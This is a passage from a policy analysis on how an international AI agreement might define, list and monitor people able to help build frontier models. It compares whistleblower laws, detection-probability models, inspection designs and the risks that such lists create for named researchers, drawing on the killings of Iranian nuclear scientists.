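### Employer, worker and cluster in different countries

Scher and colleagues give the example of a company, an employee and a cluster in three different countries, which is an ordinary situation for suppliers. Each state can obtain different evidence. The employer's state can demand contracts, the employee's state can find out where she currently lives and works, and the cluster's state can demand the facility's logs. The developer may be in a fourth country.

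Assigning entries for covered persons to the state of residence works less well for short placements. Transluce's pilot, for example, will be over in six weeks, perhaps before a worker's home state has updated its records. The developer's state is a better choice for project rosters, because the developer granted the access and can produce a record of it. The table applies these rules to four invented workers who all serve an American developer.

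| Worker | Employer | Home | Cluster | Who declares her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator on a four-month placement | Britain | Britain | United States | The United States, on the project roster |
| Cloud engineer who led part of a large run remotely | United States | India | Norway | India, as a covered person; the United States also puts her on the roster |
| Annotator working from home | United States | Kenya | Norway | Nobody by name; the United States declares the vendor |
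| Technician from an agency | Poland | Poland | Germany | Nobody by name; Germany has the site keep a record |

A residence rule should apply only to people the agreement covers because of their ability. If it also applied to annotators, Kenya would have to use files held in California to identify everyone in the country who had ever ranked answers for a foreign company.

The United States can forbid the developer to give an outside worker access until the worker's employer has supplied a name, a role and dates, even though it cannot force a British or Polish employer to hand over personnel records. This rule would miss a worker who used a colleague's account, so inspectors should compare account logs with badge records from time to time. If the employer's country had not joined the agreement, inspectors could still see that an outsider had worked on the project, though perhaps not where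 she went next.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Legislators have already decided which people around a frontier developer to protect if they report wrongdoing. Their definitions are a useful comparison, although a personnel list has a different purpose.

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The text reproduced by FindLaw defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include injury or death from a model that escapes control. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". It is based on responsibility for risk rather than ability or knowledge. A personnel list that used this definition would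 include the safety department but leave out the engineer who led pretraining.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from Chuck Grassley and colleagues, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. It defines an employer as anyone who pays the person for the work. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (July 2026) that this leaves a gap for outside evaluators. An outside evaluator works for her own organisation, so the bill would not protect her against a developer if she found that it had reported its test results selectively.

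One proposal would add anyone to whom an employer has granted access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. It would also count any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract as an employer, whether or not it pays them.

A definition tied too closely to the formal employer can exclude people who need to be covered, as happened in the United States with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Act's original sponsors objected after the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then extended the protection to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also covers contractors' employees. A personnel definition limited to a developer's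 own staff would risk similar exclusions.

The European Union's whistleblower directive bases its coverage on the information a person has acquired through work. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024) includes civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, unpaid trainees, and people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Protection continues after the job ends. Scher and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

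Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is broader still. It protects employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and "other persons with material information", along with family members and close associates who help or are at risk. Parties may not, for example, punish them by cancelling a visa. Gitau and colleagues criticise the American bill for leaving out visa status, which matters for foreign workers whose right to stay depends on their employer.

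The next table shows whether each definition would protect three people who report on a frontier developer. It leaves out other laws that might protect them.

| Definition | Developer's finance officer | Evaluator employed elsewhere | Vendor's annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Probably not | No |
| US bill | Yes | Not against the developer | Only against whoever pays her |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
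| Article X | Yes | Yes, with material information | Yes, with material information |

### Why broad protection does not require a broad list

A whistleblower provision such as Article X can cover suppliers and officials without implying that a list of AI personnel should include them, because it doesn't require anyone to write down names in advance. The annotator in the table has her rights from the start and identifies herself only if she decides to use them. A court or the verification body can then decide whether she had relevant information. A vague phrase such as "other persons with material information" does little harm in a whistleblower law, because covering someone who never reports anything creates almost no work. In a personnel definition, the same phrase would oblige a state to guess who might one day learn such information.

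Naming people can also make them harder to protect, because a host state that had compiled a list of likely witnesses would know whom to watch when a report came in. Under Article X, revealing a whistleblower's identity without authority violates the agreement. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar protection in SB 53, under which the yearly summaries of safety incidents that California will publish from 2027 must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

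Inspectors can invite an unlisted cleaner to an interview by asking for a site's badge records when they arrive and choosing from those. The employer can keep the contact details that a whistleblower programme needs, but must send everyone on site the address of an independent reporting channel. Governments can also reach their own officials without listing them. Scher cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told every employee to report activities outside the agency's charter.

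A dishonest employer could leave people out of its badge records or fail to pass on the address, but it could also leave the same people off a personnel list. Inspectors who visit the site have at least a chance of meeting the people left out.

### Declaring supplier firms

One way to deal with contractors is to declare the companies but not their workers. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for the chip industry, where states could monitor individual chip designers and manufacturing engineers, but monitoring the companies would be cheaper. Chip manufacturers depend on one another in complex ways, so a few rogue engineers would have trouble building their own factory. The companies also employ a very large number of people, which makes naming every worker even less attractive.

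Each supplier of AI services could report its frontier customers, what it delivered and how many workers it placed with them. Inspectors could compare this with the developer's account. If a cloud company reported 30 engineers at a site and the developer's roster showed 22, inspectors could ask about the difference. They could check sales of environments or specialised datasets in the same way.

The objection is that the reasoning about chip factories does not apply to software. Eight placed engineers who resign together may be able to run a large cluster for someone else, and a declaration about their former employer would show only that its headcount had fallen. An agreement could address this by exempting most supplier staff but keeping the experience threshold for everyone, so that the few engineers who have led part of a large run would remain covered persons after leaving the supplier.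 Company declarations also fail when a covert project buys through a front company, although the supplier's records would give inspectors the front company's name to investigate.

### Listing people by what they can reach

A second approach is to decide who counts by what they can access, regardless of who employs them. The wording Gitau and colleagues propose for whistleblowers would be a good starting point, because access under a written agreement is easy to document. Anthropic already sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. CNA reports that SecureBio, which has the narrow task of reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is in the first tier, while METR is in the third.

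An agreement would need its own levels, because these tiers also determine what an evaluator may publish. People who can change a large training run or copy a capable model's weights could be named individually, as could those who can read the training code or watch a run in progress. For people who see only a model's answers, a head count from the vendor would be enough.

Companies already record changes in access for security reasons and could send them automatically, which would keep such a list current even if access changes every week. A more serious problem is that access shows opportunity, not ability. METR's staff have the deepest access in Anthropic's scheme but cannot see model architecture, whereas a junior engineer with fewer permissions may be learning how to design one. Access should therefore decide who goes on a project's roster, while the experience threshold should still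 decide whom the state follows after they leave. The same division would apply to managers, most of whom would drop off the roster when their permissions ended.

Companies could also keep someone's formal access low but show her everything on a colleague's screen. Interviews might reveal this, because colleagues would describe her as part of the team.

### Officers who attest to compliance

A third approach is to name a few people at each declared developer and make them personally responsible for its statements. Scher proposes that several independent employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, periodically attest that no restricted research is active or planned. His model for executives is again the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports each quarter and provides criminal penalties for false statements.

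The signatories could be the chief executive and the heads of finance, security, infrastructure and research. For twenty developers, that would be only 100 names, many of them already public. These people would be listed because of what their jobs allow them to know, so their entries could end when they left those jobs, unless they also met the experience threshold.

An officer might sign in good faith because nobody had told her about a violation. SB 53 modestly reduces that risk. Large developers must give officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' disclosures and the company's responses, but must not send it to any officer whom a disclosure implicates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An AI agreement could also require officers to make inquiries before signing, so that an officer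 could not defend herself by saying she had never asked.

Several signatures are better than one if the signatories act independently. Suppose each of n officers has a probability p of both knowing about a violation and refusing to sign. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 10 per cent, one signatory gives a 10 per cent chance and five give 41 per cent. This value of p is invented, and the officers may not be independent. If the chief executive chooses four loyal subordinates, five signatures may give little more chance than one. Inspectors should therefore choose some of the signatories from the company's records, including people below top management.

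Scher thinks attestations require few resources but are ineffective against a highly competent adversary. That is a fair objection to relying on them to find a covert project. They are better suited to established developers, whose officers have careers and fortunes to lose and would hesitate to sign a false statement that a single whistleblower could disprove. A signed statement also makes a later prosecution simpler, because the prosecutor can point to a specific claim the officer made.

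Company officers may know nothing about a covert project run by the state, so the useful signed statements would come from the officials who control defence and intelligence spending. A government that had ordered the project would not prosecute those officials for lying about it. A later government might, which gives them some reason to refuse to sign a false statement, but inspectors could not count on that.

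## How the size of a list affects its usefulness

A definition that covers academics, contractors and company officers as well as engineers will miss fewer of the people a covert project might use. But inspectors can interview only so many people each year, and every extra name makes them less likely to reach the ones who matter. The best length for the list therefore depends partly on how many people could help build a frontier model, and nobody has counted them carefully.

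### Counting the people who could help

The most detailed published estimates are in the notes to Article IX, where Scher and colleagues put figures on five groups.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | One executive's guess of "sub-150" |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Six credit lists totalling 2,708, then rounded up |
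| People attending the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No calculation given |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Ten companies' workforces, totalling 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI websites and students on a popular course |

The smallest figure comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. He was guessing how many people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build such a model. A covert project might settle for people he would not trust.

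The figure of 5,000 starts from the people credited on six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI publish too little information for a similar count, so Scher and colleagues rounded up to allow for them and for other companies. Nearly half of the 5,000 is an allowance for people on none of the six lists.

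Google supplies two-fifths of the names that Scher and colleagues counted, perhaps because it credits people generously. The lists also differ in whom they include. Baker and colleagues left out external collaborators and found 529 contributors to Llama 3, 30 fewer than Scher and colleagues. DeepSeek's list has 199 entries, including annotators and business staff, and two people appear on it twice. Anyone who moved from Google to OpenAI between the two companies' announcements may also be in the total twice.

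Three of the six lists date from 2024, so these counts are getting old. By Zegart and Johnston's count, DeepSeek has credited many more people since then, although some of its earlier staff have left. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for all the leading companies.

The hardware figure is much too high for a list of experts. It is the total of entire workforces, based on headcounts from 2023 to 2025, and more than half of it comes from Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. But it excludes Google's chip division, whose size is unknown. Scher and colleagues think only a few thousand of the million may be crucial researchers.

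For basic knowledge, they cite 8 million users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 4.8 million students of Andrew Ng's machine learning course. The two groups could easily overlap, and neither figure shows that anyone can train a large model.

Other estimates fall between these extremes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication at "hundreds to thousands". Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure, but he bases this on the same 2025 estimates, not a new count. An experience threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have put roughly 300 to 3,000 people on the list in 2025, more than the critical group but fewer than the full technical staff of the leading companies.

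### What a thousand interviews could find

None of these sources works out how the length of a list affects the chance of finding a covert project. A simple model gives a rough idea:

chance of detection in one year = 1 − (1 − c × s × d)ᵏ

Here k is the number of people in the project, c is the share of them who are on the list, s is the share of the list that inspectors interview each year, and d is the chance that interviewing a participant exposes them. The chance that inspectors expose a given participant in a given year is csd, so the chance that they expose none of the k participants is (1 − csd)^k.

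The inputs in the next table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The project has 50 people, an interview exposes a participant 5 per cent of the time, and inspectors can conduct at most 1,000 interviews a year, with no more than one per person. The project recruits without regard to the list.

| Names on the list | Project staff on the list (c) | List interviewed (s) | Participants interviewed, on average | Chance of detection |
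|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 100% | 15 | 53% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 20% | 8 | 33% |
| 70,000 | 98% | 1.4% | 0.7 | 3% |

The longest list includes almost everyone in the project but gives the lowest chance of detection, because inspectors usually reach one participant or none. If they could interview everyone on a list, the 5,000-name list would give an 87 per cent chance of detection and the 70,000-name list 92 per cent. Those five extra percentage points would require 65,000 more interviews a year.

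The shortest list isn't ideal either, since it leaves half of the interviews unused. If a list of 1,000 names included 45 per cent of the project's staff, the chance of detection would rise to about 68 per cent. Adding names does no harm until there are as many names as interviews. After that, if inspectors choose interviewees at random, another name helps only if that person is more likely to join a covert project than the average person already listed.

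The chance of detection depends heavily on the size of the project. With 200 participants, the three lists would give chances of 95, 80 and 13 per cent. With ten, the chances would be 14, 8 and less than 1 per cent. Baker and colleagues rely on the fact that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, but they also expect automation to reduce that number. The chance that an interview exposes a participant matters just as much. If it were 1 per cent instead of 5, the 500-name list would detect a 50-person project only 14 per cent of the time.

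The formula also assumes that each participant's chance of lying successfully is independent of the others'. Real participants would probably share a cover story. In the extreme case, the story has a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that every interview would reveal, and otherwise it always holds, so interviewing more participants would hardly help. Inspectors would then detect the project about 5 per cent of the time with either of the two shorter lists, and between 2 and 3 per cent of the time with the longest.

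However, the formula leaves out inspectors' ability to compare people's answers. Fifteen participants form 105 pairs whose accounts might conflict, while eight form only 28. With the longest list, inspectors would seldom interview two participants in the same year, so they would rarely have accounts to compare. This is another reason to prefer a list short enough for inspectors to interview most of the people on it.

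### If the project avoids people on the list

A government running a covert project would have written the list, so it would know who was on it. If it recruited only unlisted people, c and the chance of detection would both fall to zero, however long the list was. The 500-name list would be the easiest to evade, because the project could hire from the thousands of other people with experience at leading companies.

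Avoiding everyone on a 5,000-name list would set the project back further. The project would lose most of the people who have worked on frontier models and would have to train others, who might need a year or two to learn to judge an untested design. The list would therefore delay the project even if it never exposed anyone. Avoiding 70,000 people would set the project back even more, but a state would have little reason to do so if hiring from that list carried only a 3 per cent chance of detection.

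A project might need only a few leading experts and could fill its other posts with unlisted people. Suppose it recruits five people from the critical group and 45 from outside every list. If inspectors interviewed all 500 people on the shortest list, including those five, they would have a 23 per cent chance of exposing the project. If the five were instead on a list of 5,000 names and inspectors chose interviewees at random, the chance would be about 5 per cent. A short list is therefore most useful when its members are hard to replace.

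The verification body could make avoidance riskier by keeping its own list of additional names, drawn from papers, conference programmes and former colleagues. To use it, inspectors would need the right to interview people whom the state had not declared, and some reason to choose a particular person. If they interviewed 200 of 70,000 conference attendees at random, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposing a project that had recruited all 50 of its staff from that group.

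### False alarms

Honest people sometimes give suspicious answers because they forget dates, contradict colleagues or refuse to discuss a former employer's secrets. If 1 per cent of innocent interviewees raised a false alarm, inspectors would have about five false alarms a year with a list of 500 names and ten with a list of 5,000 or 70,000. Even if a covert project existed, they should expect about six false alarms for every genuine one with 500 names, 25 with 5,000, and 285 with 70,000.

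Automatic employment checks could flag many more people. A national agency might match the list against payroll and tax records every month and flag anyone whose employer had not confirmed that they were at work. Some would be on parental leave, starting a company or travelling. The table assumes that, over a year, the checks flag 40 per cent of listed participants and 2 per cent of everyone else.

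| Names on the list | Participants flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 99 |
| 70,000 | 20 | 1,399 |

Expanding the list from 5,000 names to 70,000 adds about four genuine leads and 1,300 false ones. The first year of an agreement would produce more false leads, because many researchers would be changing jobs. If the checks flagged 20 per cent of innocent people, the 5,000-name list would produce about 990 false leads and the 70,000-name list nearly 14,000. In a country with no covert project, every lead would be false.

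Inspectors can clear most leads by phoning the person's new employer, but some would require an interview and a few might become diplomatic disputes. Officials who have cleared 99 people also may not look very hard at the hundredth.

### Tiers, targeted interviews and automatic checks

A tiered list divides people into groups with different duties. For example, inspectors might interview a core of 500 every year, while a wider ring of 4,500 would only have to register, keep their employment details current and give an occasional interview. If inspectors held 500 interviews in each group, the chance of detecting the 50-person project would be 59 per cent, which is higher than with either the short list alone or random interviews across all 5,000 names.

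Inspectors could also choose whom to interview by risk, for example by favouring people who had led large training runs, or former teammates who had all left their jobs in the same season. If the riskiest fifth of the 5,000-name list contained 60 per cent of the listed participants, interviewing that fifth would raise the chance of detection from 33 to 70 per cent.

But a state that worked out the selection rule could recruit only from the other four-fifths, none of whom would be interviewed. Using a quarter of the interviews for people chosen at random would lower the 70 per cent to about 62, but would give a 12 per cent chance of catching a project run by a state that knew the rule. The verification body should therefore keep its exact criteria secret and change them from time to time.

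A long list is far more useful when inspectors can use automatic checks to decide whom to interview first. The next table uses the flagging rates from the previous one, and inspectors use any remaining interviews on people chosen at random. In the last column, the project avoids hiring from the core 500 but still hires the same share of its staff from the rest of any longer list.

| Design | Project ignores the list | Project avoids the core 500 |
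|---|---|---|
| 500 names, all interviewed | 53% | 0% |
| 5,000 names, random interviews | 33% | 33% |
| Two tiers, 5,000 names in all | 59% | 20% |
| 5,000 names with employment checks | 64% | 64% |
| Two tiers with employment checks | 74% | 60% |
| 70,000 names with employment checks | 50% | 50% |

Employment checks raise the result for the longest list from 3 to 50 per cent, which removes most of the disadvantage of a longer list. This improvement depends on false alarms being rare. If the checks flagged 20 per cent of innocent people, inspectors could interview only one in 14 of those flagged, and the result for the longest list would fall to 7 per cent. The result for the 5,000-name list would still be 55 per cent.

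A state could also defeat the checks easily. It could employ the project's staff at a real laboratory, pay them through its ordinary payroll and have a manager confirm each month that they were at work. The checks would then flag participants no more often than anyone else, and the lists would work no better than they did without checks. To detect this, inspectors would have to visit some of the declared workplaces and ask colleagues what these people actually did.

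### The Oxford report's objections

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, makes the strongest published case against monitoring people. It calls monitoring relevant people "likely infeasible" and favors putting most of the effort into computing hardware.

Their main objection is that a state can give inspectors a convincing account of what one team does but can hardly show that no other team exists. Inspectors face the same difficulty with chips, but they can at least subtract the chips they have found from the number that factories have produced. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that tracing many of the others would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which approximately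 limits how large a hidden cluster could be. There is no comparable total for people with frontier skills, and a state can train more of them in secret.

Harack and colleagues also consider controls on personnel, such as background checks, travel limits, restrictions on electronic devices and bans on second jobs. A state could show inspectors all its rules and still influence its staff through secret loyalty tests or threats, and it has no credible way to give up that power. Continuous AI monitoring of key staff would not solve the problem, because inspectors would still need proof that nobody outside the monitored group could break the agreement. The recordings would also be an extremely valuable target for foreign spies.

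Harack and colleagues argue that the usefulness of interviews depends on what is at stake. When little is at stake, interviewing people across an organisation could give inspectors fairly high confidence, since nobody would go to extraordinary lengths to deceive them. When national security is at stake, the state can keep people who know about a violation away from inspectors, or involve only people it trusts. It would also fear that an interviewee might reveal unrelated secrets. Harack and colleagues conclude that states would never agree to a robust system of interviews in such circumstances.

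Harack and colleagues are only slightly more hopeful about whistleblowers. A programme could limit leaks by letting each person send a single yes-or-no signal from a neutral site and combining many signals before anyone sees the result. But the state could still hide the violation from everyone in the programme or threaten their families. They therefore expect whistleblower programmes to work in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects.

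In the model, a state lowers c by using undeclared staff and lowers d by choosing loyal people. It can also keep participants out of inspectors' reach, so that they are interviewed less often than s implies. Because the model multiplies these factors, a state can defeat the system by bringing any one of them close to zero, and neither a longer list nor more interviews would solve that.

The objection is much weaker for violations that a state did not order. A company hiding a project from its own government has less power than a state to frighten its staff, and can't keep them away from inspectors the government supports. Harack and colleagues also make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that an agreement might have to cover the most sensitive military uses of AI. A list confined to civilian developers would raise fewer concerns about secrecy.

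A state would struggle to hide people who were well known before the agreement. Anyone can look up the 470 people credited on GPT-5, so inspectors would notice if a declaration left out 40 of them. The state could use newly trained staff or give known experts convincing cover jobs, but both would take effort. Undeclared staff would become a bigger problem as more people learned their skills in secret.

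### What partial tracking could add

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that there are few enough top AI researchers that it "may be feasible" to track what a significant fraction of them are doing. Scher is also one of the Oxford report's many authors, though the report says they do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues give convincing reasons to doubt that monitoring people could provide robust proof of compliance. Scher and colleagues want to use a list alongside chip monitoring, whistleblowers and national intelligence. They expect a determined intelligence agency to detect most large projects, but concede that it might miss a few researchers with ordinary hardware, especially if they were pursuing a different approach to AI.

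Harack and colleagues themselves explain why an imperfect method can still be worth having. If two methods work independently, a covert project must evade both, so

chance of evading both = p₁ × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of evading each one. Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of evading chip monitoring. A 5,000-name list with random interviews, which misses 67 per cent of projects in the model, would reduce the overall chance of evasion to about 13 per cent. The two-tier list with employment checks would reduce it to about 5 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if the methods were not independent, for example because the same closed military base hid both the chips and the staff.

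Even chip monitoring needs other methods to supplement it. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a facility with the power of 100,000 H100s difficult to hide, but cannot rule out a hidden one with full confidence. It suggests whistleblower programmes as a complement.

Baker and colleagues add that evading chip controls also takes people, who have to find a weakness in the hardware, tamper with the chips or substitute a compromised design at the factory. An expert they interviewed who had worked in hardware manufacturing said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because it needs several approvals and physical tests. Any of them could expose the project, but most would be chip engineers or factory staff. A list limited to people who train AI models would leave them out, so inspectors would have to reach them through the companies that make the chips.

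## Risks to the people named

A good personnel list would identify the people a covert project would find hardest to replace. Anyone who wanted to cripple a country's AI work, or copy it, would want the same names. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli intelligence officials sorted Iranian nuclear scientists into four levels before Israel attacked them in June 2025. The top level was for those who had the most military expertise and would be hardest to replace.

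Killing is the gravest danger to a listed person, but probably not the most common one.

| Risk | Who might cause it | Definition that raises it most |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination | A hostile state or an extremist | Person-based, because it singles out people with rare skills |
| Coercion | The host state or a foreign one | Broad definitions that include likely witnesses |
| Recruitment by foreign intelligence | A rival state | Person-based or hybrid, because both show who has left the field |
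| Travel bans | The host state | Person-based, because coverage continues after a job ends |
| Harassment | Activists or online mobs | Broad project-based, because it names junior staff whom nobody had heard of |
| Lost work | Employers | Person-based or hybrid, because reporting duties follow the person to a new job |

An engineer who loses her job when frontier training stops would interest a foreign recruiter, and a leaked entry about her would show what she had worked on. Companies might also hesitate to hire her if inspectors were likely to contact them. A project roster would pose less risk to her because it would show only that she had left.

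### Sanctions lists and the killing of Iranian scientists

The UN Security Council began naming people connected with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes in December 2006. *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (UN Security Council, 2025) names 43 people, including generals, a bank chairman and managers of nuclear sites. Sixteen entries give passport numbers, but only the bank chairman's gives an address.

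Two of the scientists on the list later died in attacks. Iran Watch's *Mohsen Fakhrizadeh* records that the Council listed Fakhrizadeh, the reputed head of Iran's nuclear weapons work, in March 2007, and that assassins killed him in November 2020. Iran Watch's *Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani* gives the same listing date for Abbasi-Davani, who survived an assassination attempt in 2010 and died in an Israeli strike in June 2025.

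The order of events doesn't show that the list led to the attacks. Fakhrizadeh died more than thirteen years after the Council listed him, and his name was public before the listing. Emptywheel's *Googling Laptops of Death* (2006) discusses a press article that had already placed him at the centre of suspected weapons work.

A junior State Department officer found some of the first names proposed for sanctions by searching Google for terms such as "Iran and nuclear" and choosing the people with the most hits. The CIA had refused to supply any names, citing its workload and the need to protect its sources. *Google Monkeys Go Nuclear* (2006), which quotes the Washington Post's report, adds that the CIA eventually approved a handful of names but did not believe any of those people were connected with the suspected weapons project. A list compiled this way would be of little use to an intelligence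 service that was already watching the programme.

Comparing the names on the lists with the names of the dead is a better test. Israel's army has named eleven nuclear scientists it killed in June 2025, and only Abbasi-Davani was on the UN list. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* shows that the United States had sanctioned seven of the eleven. This could mean that Israel used the American sanctions to choose targets, but the sanctions and the attacks may also have had a common source. Five of the seven sanctions date from 2019, the year after Israel stole an archive on the weapons programme from Tehran, and the archive places several of the men at the programme's meetings and tests. The other four of the eleven do not appear to have been under UN or American sanctions, so Israel must have identified them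 in some other way.

Not everyone on the UN list was attacked. The Council listed Mohammad Eslami in 2008, and he was running Iran's atomic energy agency when Frontline interviewed him after the war for *Strike on Iran* (2025).

*Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Israeli analysts started with the 100 most important scientists and narrowed them to about a dozen. The analysts drew on decades of espionage to compile a dossier on each man's work, movements and home. On this evidence, the attackers did not need the UN's list to learn the names.

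They did need to know where each man was. According to a newspaper account on Magzter, Israel killed nine of them almost simultaneously so that they could not go into hiding. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber was away from home when the first strikes came, and the missile meant for him killed his 17-year-old son. Israel killed him eleven days later at a relative's house about 200 miles away, where he had gone for his son's mourning ceremony. Mekhennet and colleagues verified 15 civilian deaths in that strike. A current address can therefore be more dangerous than a name. The draft by If Anyone Builds It would allow monitoring of "whereabouts", and this danger is a reason to prefer monitoring employment instead.

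Neighbours of the people named are also at risk. The strike on Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi's apartment in Tehran killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Residents of his block told Frontline that they knew him only as a physicist who ran a university.

### Iran's claims that inspectors leaked names

Iran has repeatedly blamed the International Atomic Energy Agency for exposing its scientists. In 2010, days after a bomb killed the physicist Majid Shahriari, Iran's intelligence minister claimed that the agency's inspectors included spies (Gulf News, *Iran says UN agency sending spies, not inspectors*). In a letter quoted in *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011), Iran's envoy accused the agency of turning scientists into targets by publishing their names in a report.

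After another bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012, an Iranian diplomat said there was a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the Security Council's sanctions list and the agency's interviews with scientists, RFE/RL reported. Ahmadi Roshan is not among the 43 people on the sanctions list, so the attackers cannot have learned his name from it.

The claim about interviews is harder to check. The Tower quotes a letter to the agency's head that complains about his request for evidence and offers him a book published by an Iranian news agency. *Iranians Finger Mole In Nuclear Scientist Murders* (Schone and Cole, 2011) describes an intelligence report that Iranian investigators were also investigating a colleague of Darioush Rezaeinejad, whom gunmen had shot that summer, on suspicion of leaking information about him.

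Sensitive details of a state's dealings with inspectors can still reach the press. In December 2011 the Associated Press reported that Iran had told the agency that Asghar Hashemitabar worked in its nuclear programme, but would not let inspectors question him. He was one of the eleven scientists killed in 2025. Israel had the stolen archive and its own files by then, so the article probably made little difference. But such articles give states reason to wonder who else has seen the names they give to inspectors.

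Suspicion of a leak can damage verification even if nobody proves one, because a state can cite the suspicion when refusing an interview. This may be an excuse, since Iran had already refused to let the agency interview Fakhrizadeh by March 2007, years before most of the killings.

Attackers killed hundreds of academics in Iraq in the years after the 2003 invasion. Many of the victims worked in medicine, law or the humanities, and few of the cases were solved. Motives seem to have included sectarian hatred, politics and ransom. Iraq had given UN inspectors the names of some 400 people from its weapons programmes by January 2003, but there is no good public evidence that the killers used those names. The range of the victims' fields suggests that a university post alone can make someone a target in a collapsing state.

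### Travel limits and threats to AI staff

China already restricts some AI researchers without any treaty. In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of data leaks, theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that by May 2026, staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad if they did advanced AI work that the government considered strategically important. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers handing their passports over to their employers.

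The accounts of the 2026 restrictions all rely on one Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another. They are, however, consistent with published rules. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that Chinese investment rules in force since July 2026 restrict sending technical personnel across borders.

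A government that can stop frontier AI personnel at the border must already have identified them. It would learn little from a treaty list, but the treaty would give it a respectable reason to keep their passports, since it could look like a violation if a researcher went abroad and stopped reporting. Governments that don't already control these people's travel would have to compile a register for the first time, and a later government might use it for other purposes. An agreement should therefore forbid states from restricting people's travel merely because they are on the list, and let those it covers report a move after it happens.

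Threats against staff at American AI labs have so far come from individuals. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat to harm its employees, which Wired linked to a man formerly associated with the activist group Stop AI. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco house. Neither incident required secret information, because Altman is famous and OpenAI's offices are easy to find.

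It is unclear whether anyone has yet attacked an AI researcher for their technical knowledge. Majid Tajan Jari, a prominent Iranian AI specialist, died in the June 2025 war, but the Institute for Science and International Security says he may have died only because a building opposite his home exploded.

A leaked list would help some attackers more than others. A major intelligence service can find most senior AI researchers from credit lists and conference talks, but it would still learn from the list which deputy actually led a training run and who had quietly moved to a new employer. A lone extremist might otherwise know only the chief executive's name, so the same leak could expose hundreds of unprotected engineers to attack.

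### Lessons from the OPCW's rules

Several rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex would suit a list of people. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs, and its staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. As far as verification allows, staff must store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility it concerns. They sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

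Other parts of the annex would not protect listed people well. Parties routinely receive one another's declarations, so names in a declaration could reach almost every government. The annex also treats information as confidential if the state designates it so or if disclosure could damage the state or the mechanisms for implementing the Convention, but harm to an individual is not a criterion.

Under the draft by If Anyone Builds It, the verification body's reports to its Executive Council would keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible" to protect the secrets of individuals and parties. This leaves open whether the reports, which governments would read, may contain names. A safer rule would let the body report totals, discrepancies and suspected violations to governments, but release a name only when an investigation needed it.

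### What each safeguard would cost

Every person who can read a list is a possible leak. If each of m readers has a probability q of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, then

chance of a leak within t years = 1 − (1 − q)^(m × t)

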